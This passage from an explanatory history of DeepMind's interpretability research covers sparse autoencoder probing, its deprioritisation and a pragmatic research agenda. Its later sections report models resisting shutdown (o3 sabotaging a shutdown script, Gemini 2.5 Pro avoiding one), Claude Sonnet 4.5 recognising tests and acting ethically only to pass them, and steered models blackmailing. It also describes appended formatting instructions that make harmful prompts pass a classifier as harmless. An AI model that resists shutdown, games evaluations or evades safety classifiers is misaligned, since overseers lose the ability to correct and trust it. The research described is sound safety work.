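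This is a good argument about the training data, where extra freedom helps a probe fit the labels. It may not hold on OOD data, because restricting a classifier can prevent it from using misleading cues, which is why the team made its prediction. But the reader also pointed out that the restriction helps only if the model's concepts match those behind the labels. The model might represent a concept close to harmful intent that agrees with the labels 98% of the time. An SAE that found this concept would describe the model correctly but still lose the test. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

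Marks, the Anthropic researcher who had worked on the hidden-goal exercise, made a related objection. He thought sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, a question that is not specific to SAEs. He thought it would be fairer to let a person read the latents and decide which ones the probe may use, because that would make use of the latents' interpretability.

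Nanda replied to Marks that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied if the SAE probes had been only slightly worse than the linear probes, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

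Subhash and Josh, the lead researchers of the "living room" study, also wrote *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. A commenter on that post gave another reason why a perfect SAE might do worse than a linear probe. A concept may be a combination of many basic features, and a linear probe can use all of them while a sparse probe can use only *k*. A linear probe also has the advantage if the chosen layer does not represent the concept directly, because it can still combine many weakly related features.

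These objections limit what the experiment shows about how well SAEs describe a model. They matter less to people who need to detect harmful prompts. Those people usually know what to look for and can collect examples, and linear probes, the simpler method, did better in this test.

The result does not hold for every task. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Yeo, Prakash and colleagues found that latents related to refusal helped probes generalise to unfamiliar adversarial prompts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined whether a model represents a question as answerable. Linear probes were more accurate than the best latents on familiar data (about 0.9 against 0.8), but a few latents matched the probes on some out-of-distribution data.

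### The question-mark latent

SAEs did help find a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, the team looked at the latents that best separated Alpaca's harmless prompts from HarmBench's harmful ones. One of the best seemed to detect question marks. The team checked the prompts and found that Alpaca included questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. The datasets also differed in other ways, such as how often prompts ended in brackets, so the team standardised the formatting to remove these differences.

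This correction probably helped the linear probe. Without it, the probe would presumably have learned to use question marks and brackets and done worse on OOD data. Some of the linear probe's near-perfect score may therefore be due to the SAE. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs. They doubted they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, unless they had read the prompts.

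Kantamneni and colleagues showed that linear probes can also reveal such flaws. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent that detected punctuation was among their best, because the AI's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, the tokens it scored highest were also mostly punctuation.

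A second dataset labelled sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, but some of the labels appeared to be wrong. One latent seemed to detect bad grammar, yet its output often didn't match the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the original label in 25% of cases. On these disputed sentences, the single latent matched the language models' judgments more often than an ordinary probe did, though the probe had also identified many of the mislabelled sentences.

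Subhash and Josh still found SAEs considerably easier to use for this work, because websites such as Neuronpedia already provide descriptions of the latents. They also expected that an ordinary probe could miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest cue, while an SAE lists many cues separately. Because the purpose is to inspect the data, the SAE does not have to belong to the model that will be trained on it, so a researcher could use Gemma Scope to check a dataset before training a much larger model.

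### Weighting latents by frequency

The team also tested whether finetuning had made the SAEs easier to interpret. As in the JumpReLU study, a language model explained each latent and then estimated its activity. The score was the correlation between the estimated and true activity.

Researchers usually average these scores over all latents, so a latent active on one token in a million counts as much as one active on every second token. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which the average is misleading. An SAE for Gemma 2 9B would have 131,000 latents, most of which would each detect one particular pair of words. The remaining 3,584, one for each dimension of the residual stream, would reconstruct everything else in an unreadable way. More than 97% of the latents would have clear explanations, but the ones that do most of the reconstruction would not.

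They recommended also calculating an average in which each latent counts in proportion to how often it is active:

`weighted score = Σ (frequency × score) / Σ frequency`

The following example compares two imaginary SAEs with two latents each. The last row gives a new training penalty that the team introduced to discourage frequent latents:

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which each latent is active | 20% and 20% | 39% and 1% |
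| Interpretability scores | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Ordinary average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| L0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic frequency penalty | 1.2 | 1.92 |

The ordinary average makes the two SAEs look equally interpretable. The weighted average for SAE B is (0.39 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) / 0.4 = 0.12, because nearly all its activity comes from the latent that is hard to explain.

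### A penalty for frequent latents

The two SAEs also have the same L0, which is the sum of their latents' frequencies (0.2 + 0.2 and 0.39 + 0.01 both equal 0.4). The usual penalty for JumpReLU SAEs depends only on this sum. Training can therefore produce a few very frequent latents if they improve the reconstruction, as long as others become rarer to compensate.

Smith and colleagues added a term based on the square of each latent's frequency. If *p* is the frequency of a latent and φ is a constant chosen by the researcher, a penalty of this kind is:

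`penalty = Σ p + Σ p² / φ`

With φ = 0.1, the penalty for SAE A is 0.4 + (0.04 + 0.04) / 0.1 = 1.2. For SAE B it is 0.4 + (0.1521 + 0.0001) / 0.1, or about 1.92, so training now favours SAE A if the reconstructions are equally good.

The pressure on a single latent is the slope of its penalty, 1 + 2*p*/φ, which is 1.2 for the latent active on 1% of tokens and 8.8 for the one active on 39%. Rare latents are treated almost as before. Using only the squares would be simpler but would put too little pressure on very rare latents. Smith and colleagues report that the resulting SAE has few very rare or very frequent latents.

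The team trained SAEs with the new penalty on layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 9B, using chat data. Latents that fire very often largely disappeared, while the frequency distribution of the others hardly changed. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty at the same L0, but compared well with Gated and TopK SAEs. Unweighted averages of interpretability showed no clear pattern. Weighted averages tended to be higher with the new penalty than with the ordinary one, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0.

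The scores could improve without the SAE becoming a better description of the model. Suppose training replaces the latent active on 39% of tokens with four latents, each active on a different quarter of those tokens. L0 stays the same, but the squared term falls from 1.52 to 0.38. If the four new latents are just as hard to explain, the SAE is no easier to interpret. Smith and colleagues raised this possibility and had not tested the new SAEs on probing or steering. They were also unsure whether researchers should try to remove frequent latents at all.

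Later evidence suggests that many of these latents should stay. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma Scope latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of these latents from the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned almost no frequent latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of less frequent latents, frequent ones still formed. The frequent latents therefore came from something in the activations, not just from the training method.

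Many of the frequent latents came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A latent's value cannot be negative, so if a model uses one direction to track a quantity that can be positive or negative, the SAE needs one latent for each sign, and both may be active often. Some frequent latents tracked a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, while others were related to the first letter of the next word or to how uncertain the model was about its prediction.

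Sun and colleagues questioned the new frequency penalty, which their co-author Rajamanoharan had helped to develop. They could explain fewer than half of the frequent latents, and thought some of the rest might be noisy mixtures of rarer features.

The share of latents that are very frequent varies greatly between SAEs. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), typically 0.02–0.04% of an SAE's latents were active on more than 90% of inputs, but in one JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, 10.18% were. Google DeepMind kept a modified version of the frequency penalty for Gemma Scope 2 and found that a strong enough penalty could eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

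## March 2025: the decision to deprioritize sparse autoencoders

In the same post that reported the harmful-intent test, Smith and colleagues announced that the team was setting fundamental SAE research aside "for the moment" to explore other areas. Fundamental research meant work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves, such as the Gated and JumpReLU designs. The team would keep SAEs as one tool among several.

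The team still expected SAEs to help in some situations, particularly in exploring puzzling behaviour in a model, and it did not advise everyone to stop working on them. It might return to SAE research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if researchers made significant progress on the main faults. But it thought SAEs and their relatives, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon and might never do so. It also speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs.

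The team named three areas it meant to explore instead:

- model diffing, which looks for what changed inside a model between two versions, such as before and after finetuning
- model organisms of deception, which are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can study them
- "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer

Smith and colleagues also advised researchers who continued with SAEs to put less effort into reconstructing activations more accurately at a given sparsity, which had been the aim of the team's own two redesigns. They thought it more valuable to identify, measure and try to remove the limitations that hold SAEs back on practical tasks. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with much less compute, even if quality suffered a little. If an SAE is only a useful approximation, and not a list of the model's true concepts,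 a slightly worse one may be good enough.

### The argument

The reasoning behind the decision has four steps:

1. If SAEs were a large advance, it would not be hard to find important tasks on which they beat simpler methods.
2. Researchers had tried several such tasks and found few successes, mostly in narrow or contrived settings.
3. SAEs in their current form are therefore unlikely to transform interpretability.
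4. The hope that they would do so was the best justification for the field's large investment, so that investment is probably too large.

The harmful-intent test was only part of the evidence for deprioritizing sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues called its results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change. Nanda later wrote that team members disagreed about how much weight the test deserved.

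The first step is weaker than it looks, because SAEs are attractive mainly for their ability to find concepts nobody has specified. Tasks with labelled examples of a known concept don't test this ability, but researchers tend to choose them because they are the easiest to score. Smith and colleagues recognised this problem. They compared themselves to people with a hammer looking for a nail, and wrote that a single success or failure is little evidence about other tasks.

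Most SAE research had measured reconstruction and sparsity instead of usefulness. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task of this kind, and two in which they had not. Each of the three successful studies examined a single example, and the quality of the baselines varied. Five studies are a small basis for concluding that successes are rare, so that conclusion depends heavily on how thorough the newer studies were.

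### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test, using 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs. They compared these probes with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, and four other standard classifiers, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

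Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a researcher who already had the five ordinary methods would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the best method on separate validation data and only then measured its score on the test data. Choosing by test score would tend to make adding a sixth method seem useful even if all six were equally good, because some would score higher by luck on any one test set.

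With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit here, because an ordinary probe can learn a good direction when it has enough examples. They expected SAEs to help more in four harder conditions:

- very few training examples (from 2 to 1,024)
- unbalanced data, with positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the total
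- wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped at random
- test data of a different kind from the training data, such as translated prompts or cartoon characters in place of historical figures

SAE probes brought no improvement on average in the first two conditions. In the other two, validation data would have poorly predicted test performance, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on data that differed in kind from the training data. That last comparison used only eight datasets, but its result agrees with the harmful-intent test.

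Earlier versions of the work had been more favourable to SAEs. Subhash and Josh write that SAE results repeatedly looked promising until they found a stronger baseline. For example, SAE probes had seemed to perform better on some very noisy datasets, but the researchers could not reliably predict which method would perform better. They write that they had wanted SAEs to succeed, which makes the negative result more convincing.

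The design still favoured ordinary probes in one way: the researchers used the same layer for every task and had chosen it based on the baselines' performance. The commenter who had pointed out that ordinary probes cope better with a badly chosen layer proposed selecting each method's layer from several options. One respondent conceded that the objection was fair but doubted that the change would make much difference.

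### Unlearning hazardous biology

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested whether SAEs could remove dangerous knowledge from a model without damaging the rest of its knowledge. The tests used 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that could be relevant to weapons, and the chat versions of two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B.

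A model that guesses will get a quarter of four-option questions right, so a correct answer does not prove that it has the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues therefore kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, which left 172 questions for Gemma 2B.

Their method looks for latents that are active on hazardous biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents becomes active, the method replaces its value with a fixed negative number. One latent in Gemma 2B, for instance, was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues tried different values for it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, to which the correct answer was A:

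| Value given to the latent | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | none; the model still gave A a probability above 99% |
| −10 to −15 | A became less likely and C more likely |
| about −20 | the model gave C, a wrong answer, a probability above 99% |

Switching the latent off therefore did nothing, and the researchers had to make its activation strongly negative. The model's answers to unrelated questions changed only when the value went below −30. But the intervention worked for only 19 of the 24 orders of the options.

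An SAE could remove the answer to a single question quite precisely, but to cover many topics, Farrell and colleagues had to change 10 or more latents at once. They compared this method in Gemma 2 2B with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which finetunes a model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on other text. Both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, but seemed to do less damage to the prediction of ordinary web text.

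RMU is also an imperfect baseline, because some of its apparent forgetting may have been a bias toward the first option. After RMU, Gemma 2B chose option A on 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before. The SAE method leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still in the model. The method could help a company that lets users reach a model only through its own servers, but it would not protect a model that anyone can download.

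Farrell and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which direction they pushed the activation. They used the same latents to decide when to intervene, but pushed along a randomly chosen latent's direction. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge. In Gemma 2B, it worked as well as the original directions, which suggests that the SAE was mainly detecting biology and that almost any large disturbance would then have spoiled the answer. The study is therefore some evidence that SAEs can recognise a topic, but weaker evidence that they show how to remove it.

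### Steering and deception

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods for steering a model towards a chosen concept and for detecting concepts in text. In the steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, while also bringing in a concept, such as baseball. Another language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

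`score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)`

A fluent and relevant poem that mentions baseball awkwardly might receive 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is also 0. A method therefore cannot score well by repeating "baseball" endlessly, or by writing a good poem about something else.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best. SAEs also did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs steered better than the directions of linear probes, although probes had beaten them at detecting harmful requests, so the ranking of the two methods can change with the task. A probe's direction only has to separate two groups of texts, and adding it to an activation may not produce the concept.

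The steering result depends partly on how Wu and colleagues chose the latents. They used existing descriptions, written by language models, of the texts that activate each latent. Such a description may not accurately describe the effect of increasing the latent's activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later chose latents using labelled data and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common finetuning method, although prompting still did better. Prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but users can also rely on that training when they want a model to write about a particular topic.

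Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, on detecting deceptive behaviour. In that work, linear probes again did better than SAE probes. Detecting deception is closer to what the team hoped SAEs would eventually do than identifying front-page headlines is.

The studies are not fully independent of the DeepMind team, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote the probing study and Conmy co-wrote the unlearning study. But no member of the team worked on *AxBench*, and the four tasks are quite different. Together, the studies are good evidence that existing SAEs are not generally better than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

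### Where SAEs had done better

Anthropic's researchers had reported a more favourable result on probing. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They described the work as preliminary. SAE classifiers performed about as well as ordinary probes or slightly better on artificial prompts, but slightly worse on the dataset labelled "human".

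The difference was largest on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or converted into base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. The SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, against 0.90 for the ordinary probe. In the DeepMind and Kantamneni tests, by contrast, SAE probes had lost more accuracy than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data.

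One possible reason is how Bricken and colleagues combined information from different tokens. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. This makes sense for a latent that represents a dangerous pathogen, because its highest value shows whether the prompt mentions one. They did the same for each coordinate of the raw activations, where it makes less sense because a single coordinate may not mean anything on its own. The highest values can also form a vector that the model never computed. For example, if two tokens have the activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), the highest values are (3, 4).

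Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use every token, they beat the baselines on 19.6%. The researchers then let the baseline use every token too, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the figure fell to 8.7%. A weak baseline therefore explains much of the apparent advantage in their experiments. They could not check whether it also explains Anthropic's result because they did not have the dataset.

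Bricken and colleagues had stronger evidence that SAEs help people find flaws in a classifier, even one that does not use an SAE. One latent that predicted "harmless" was active on instructions for formatting academic papers, such as a word limit or a request for italics. The researchers wrote three such instructions and added each to the end of 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE classifier and the ordinary probe, which did not use the SAE, then labelled almost all of the 900 new prompts harmless.

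For comparison, they looked at the individual coordinates that mattered most to the ordinary probe. The endings they found this way, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective. This was a weak baseline, because single coordinates seldom have a clear meaning. A fairer comparison would have been to run the whole probe over a large body of text, as Kantamneni and colleagues did to find the punctuation cue in their AI-text dataset.

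Adam Karvonen and colleagues applied SAEs to a problem at Benchify, a company that used language models to write software tests. Benchify wanted the model to avoid regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. The model already had a long list of instructions, and when the company stressed this one, it followed others less reliably. Karvonen and colleagues instead suppressed latents for regular expressions, and only when those latents were active. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this worked better than the baselines when labelled data were scarce.

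Smith and colleagues accepted this as a real success with a clear comparison, but thought the concept was unusually simple for an SAE to capture. The comparison also left out an obvious alternative, which is to use ordinary software to find tests that contain regular expressions, discard them, and ask the model to try again. Karvonen agreed that this would be a strong baseline, but his group had not tried it. Benchify had not put the SAE method into production.

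Anthropic's hidden-goal exercise is closer to the uses that safety researchers care about. The team that found the planted goal fastest used an SAE, and Smith and colleagues mention auditing as one of the few promising applications for SAEs. But Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which searches the model's training data by meaning instead of exact words, had turned out to be a good baseline. This makes the SAE's success less impressive, although semantic search requires access to the training data.

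In several of these cases, SAEs helped people notice something they had not thought to look for. The second step of the team's argument is therefore stronger for detecting known concepts than for discovery, where researchers had done few careful comparisons. Smith and colleagues allowed for this, since they expected SAEs to remain useful for exploration. It is less clear that usefulness for exploration would be too small a benefit to justify the field's investment in them. Nanda leaned towards thinking that discovery should be the field's central focus, though he saw good arguments on both sides.

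### Known faults and practical usefulness

The team also based its decision on faults in SAEs that researchers can observe without testing them on a practical task:

- *Feature absorption.* A narrow latent takes the place of a broader one on some inputs, as "short" did with "starts with S".
- *Missing concepts.* The dictionary may have no latent for something the model represents.
- *Reconstruction error.* Part of the activation is not in the reconstruction at all.
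- *Noisy readings.* When a latent is only weakly active, the text often does not fit its apparent meaning.

These faults are good evidence that latents are not the model's true concepts. Smith and colleagues thought sparse autoencoders were far from finding such concepts. They doubted that further work could remove all the faults, and were not sure that a set of true concepts exists.

How much a fault in an SAE matters depends on the task. Absorption is a serious problem in a monitor for deception, but much less so for someone looking for flaws in a dataset. That person needs only a few clear examples to form a suspicion, and can then check it by reading the data. Bricken and colleagues found academic formatting this way, even though their SAE left out much information. A classifier they trained only on what the SAE had failed to reconstruct did about as well as one trained on the latents.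 They suspected that the cause was shrinkage, which would leave a small remnant of every feature in the error.

Correcting a fault in an SAE doesn't necessarily make it more useful either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the difference was not statistically significant. Subhash and Josh report that newer designs also don't consistently improve on most of the practical tasks in SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. Sparser SAEs also produced worse probes, though researchers had treated sparsity as a virtue for two years.

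The newest of the eight designs was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes together. Smith and colleagues singled it out as encouraging because a fairly small change to the training loss had greatly reduced absorption, a known fault. The probing comparison included this design, but the reduction in absorption had not yet clearly improved probes, which shows why they also wanted researchers to measure practical benefits.

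### Marks's objections

Marks thought the harmful-intent experiment tested something other than the quality of SAEs, and he also questioned the team's conclusions from the wider evidence. He agreed that poor reconstruction and unclear latents were reasons to think less of SAEs in particular. But he thought that when a simple method solves a task as well as an SAE does, the result often counts against interpretability as a whole, because it shows that the task did not require explaining the model's internals.

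Marks's examples show how the lesson depends on the baseline. Semantic search does not examine the model at all, so its success in the hidden-goal exercise mainly shows that training data are easier to understand than he had realised. Using a linear probe to find misleading cues in a dataset is arguably interpretability, so in that case one interpretability method outperforms another. Marks would count a probe that only sorts prompts into harmful and harmless as an ordinary classifier, because nobody tries to understand its direction.

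If he is right, the harmful-intent result gives the team little reason to prefer other kinds of interpretability to SAEs. One commenter, apparently a member of the team, largely accepted this but still considered interpretability worthwhile, because methods that look only at a model's behaviour may stop working for questions they can answer today. But researchers should try strong baselines on every new project and get excited only when interpretability helps with a problem that those baselines cannot solve. Nanda's more practical point, that SAEs should work on tasks people care about, holds whatever the best-performing method is called.

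Marks and the team also discussed how complete an explanation needs to be. Many people had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan to list everything a model represents and check the list for anything dangerous. The plan would require nearly complete and accurate dictionaries. Marks had never been sure that such detail would be much more valuable than a vague, approximate account. He treated SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering, loosely connected to the model's mechanisms, so he had less reason to be disappointed. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete list had to change their expectations considerably.

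The reply on baselines took a similar view of SAEs, comparing them to other methods that find patterns in unlabelled data. It left open whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than alternatives that need no expensive training or access to a model's activations. Marks added that if interpretability will ever be useful, even vague interpretability should already be useful, which is close to the first step of the team's own argument. He and the team disagreed more about which tasks give interpretability a fair chance than about whether to demand practical results.

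Marks thought the best tasks were those where researchers know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolate it. His example came from his earlier work on *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of short biographies labeled by occupation. A classifier trained on such data may use gender as a cue. The usual way to prevent this is to collect examples in which gender and occupation are unrelated. Marks and his colleagues instead examined the latents the classifier depended on and removed those related to gender, a method they called SHIFT. They had to know that gender was the problem, but the method didn't require gender labels.

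A simpler method later did well on the same task by deleting gendered words from the text. Marks said this made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems. He did not think it refuted the general argument, because deleting words works only when the unwanted cue is visible in particular words.

Kantamneni and colleagues came close to the test Marks had said would be fairer when they removed irrelevant latents from their probes, but they used a language model instead of a person to judge relevance. The model ranked eight latents for each of three datasets. On out-of-distribution data, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC by just 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to require all eight.

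Another participant asked whether the problem Marks described would arise in practice, since researchers could probably isolate the unwanted cue if they put as much work into collecting data as interpretability requires. This is a strong reply for biographies, because male nurses and female surgeons are easy to find. It is weaker for another of Marks's examples, a model whose answers may match what people already believe instead of what the model represents as true. To separate the two with data, researchers need questions that people get wrong but whose right answers are known. They can find plenty of these on settled subjects, but not on subjects where no human yet knows the answers.

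## December 2025: the team's pragmatic approach and its critics

On 1 December 2025, nine months after setting SAE research aside, the team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It gave up its aim of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Instead, it would choose specific problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities, and measure its progress on today's models. According to Rob Wiblin, who had interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours that July, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead.

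The team gave two main reasons for its pragmatic approach. Language models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted, such as acting differently during tests. Progress towards complete explanations had also been disappointing. The team had run into several obstacles in its own work, including superposition, self-repair, and persistent SAE reconstruction errors. Newer models are even harder to explain because they write long chains of reasoning and use software tools.

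### How a project should run

A project starts with what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help make AGI safe. Researchers can rarely test such a goal directly, because it usually concerns models that do not exist yet. They therefore choose a *proxy task*, something they can measure on current models. The post gives these examples, among others:

| Long-term goal | Proxy task |
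|---|---|
| Identify hidden goals in powerful models | Give a model a known goal, and see whether researchers who don't know it can find it |
| Detect deception | Detect lies that occur in ordinary use, such as when a model denies having faked a test |
| Stop models from acting differently when tested | Suppress this behaviour in a current model |
| Control what finetuning teaches when a misleading cue cannot be removed from the data | Train on data in which every example has the cue, and stop the model from learning it without changing the data |

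A proxy task is good if success would convince researchers they were closer to the long-term goal. It can stop being good if they optimise for it too hard. For example, a lie detector that recognised only statements like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test but miss real deception.

Researchers can also start from curiosity, as long as they choose a setting that is likely to matter and set a time limit. The team aims for two weeks. At the end, the researchers look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the deadline once.

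The confirming test should make sense to someone outside interpretability. For example, a researcher might report that an SAE latent has a causal effect and seems to represent awareness of being tested. The team would be more convinced by evidence that steering the model with a vector made from prompts about tests leads it to blackmail people more often.

In every project, the team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering vectors and probes. It develops new methods only when these fail. This takes the team beyond mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense, because it now also uses models' internals for purposes other than explanation, such as monitoring, and explains some behaviour without looking at internals.

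### The verdict on 2024

The team criticized its own earlier work by this standard, writing that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction instead of on proxy tasks. It had taken up SAEs in the hope that they could make any activation interpretable, but felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether they could. Nanda said much the same about the first half of 2024 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post.

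Nobody knew how to interpret the scores. Gated SAEs clearly improved on standard ones by these measures, but researchers couldn't tell from that whether an SAE could help detect deception, or how small the error would have to be before it could. The team learned far more from testing SAEs on tasks such as unlearning and classifying harmful requests.

Some of the 2024 work made those tests possible, since the harmful-request test and the study of 113 datasets both used Gemma Scope. The SAE redesigns are harder to defend, because Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant difference between probes based on older and newer designs. The team could probably have learned the same lessons with the older ones.

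Google DeepMind still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as the latents for known and unknown entities. It also cites one study in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers for personal information than the alternative, although they did worse on English-only data.

The team also set a higher bar for research on toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and model organisms with deliberately planted faults. It thinks findings from these settings can too easily be quirks that do not occur in leading models. Projects that use such models therefore need an especially convincing goal and proxy task. Research on Tracr's compiled transformers would presumably have to meet the same bar.

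One commenter argued that model organisms may sometimes be the better proxies, because future models will differ from current ones in predictable ways. For example, a more capable model may notice when researchers write the start of its answer to get a secret out of it. The commenter said researchers could study this now by training a model to recognise the trick. In reply, someone who appears to be Nanda accepted using model organisms to test a narrow prediction like this one, but doubted that researchers could explore such a model freely and expect their discoveries to apply elsewhere.

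### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The team's main example of useful interpretability came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, and the measured rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although in 2024 the DeepMind team would have expected them to make such steering easier.

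The usual alternative is to write more realistic tests. But the model can detect text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing them. Steering avoids this problem by changing the model's activations instead of the test.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the vector also contains concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could cause bad behaviour that the model would otherwise never show. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but considers it important to check. It also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. Because the measured rate depends on which vector researchers choose, and because the tests were highly contrived, 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet misbehaves in ordinary use.

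This example is better evidence for simple methods than for choosing a proxy task in advance. Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check, but not very helpful during the research. The DeepMind team attributes his group's success partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is more to discover. It expects most researchers lack these advantages and need stricter limits on exploration.

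### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown script

The team's own example was an investigation of models that resist being shut down. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had given models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs.

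Nanda told Wiblin he had worried that this might be real self-preservation. Rajamanoharan began with the simplest method, reading what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while deciding what to do. According to its reasoning, the model had to finish the maths problems and could not do so if the machine shut down. In some runs, the reasoning also included the possibility that getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle.

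The team then varied the instructions to test this explanation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a run counted as compliant only if Gemini immediately requested the next problem and so triggered the shutdown. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs:

| What the instructions said | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
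| Complying with shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after the machine is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request moved to after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

Gemini's 7% compliance rate counted reading a file, saving its results or submitting its answers early as non-compliance, so it did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, and in Palisade's original tests Gemini had complied every time with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

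The team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour and that the experiment provided little evidence of a drive for self-preservation. The experiment did not rule out such a drive, because a thousand runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, and Gemini may not have treated the threat as real. In 89% of the non-compliant runs where the instructions had warned it about a shutdown, Gemini's reasoning included doubts about whether the message was part of the real challenge.

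A commenter objected that the team had explained away the worrying part, which was Gemini's reasoning about the maths problems. That reasoning fits a long-standing prediction by safety researchers that AI systems will resist shutdown because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. On this view, the result with the clearer prompt shows only that Gemini currently follows the instruction despite that reasoning, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful action that might help with some task.

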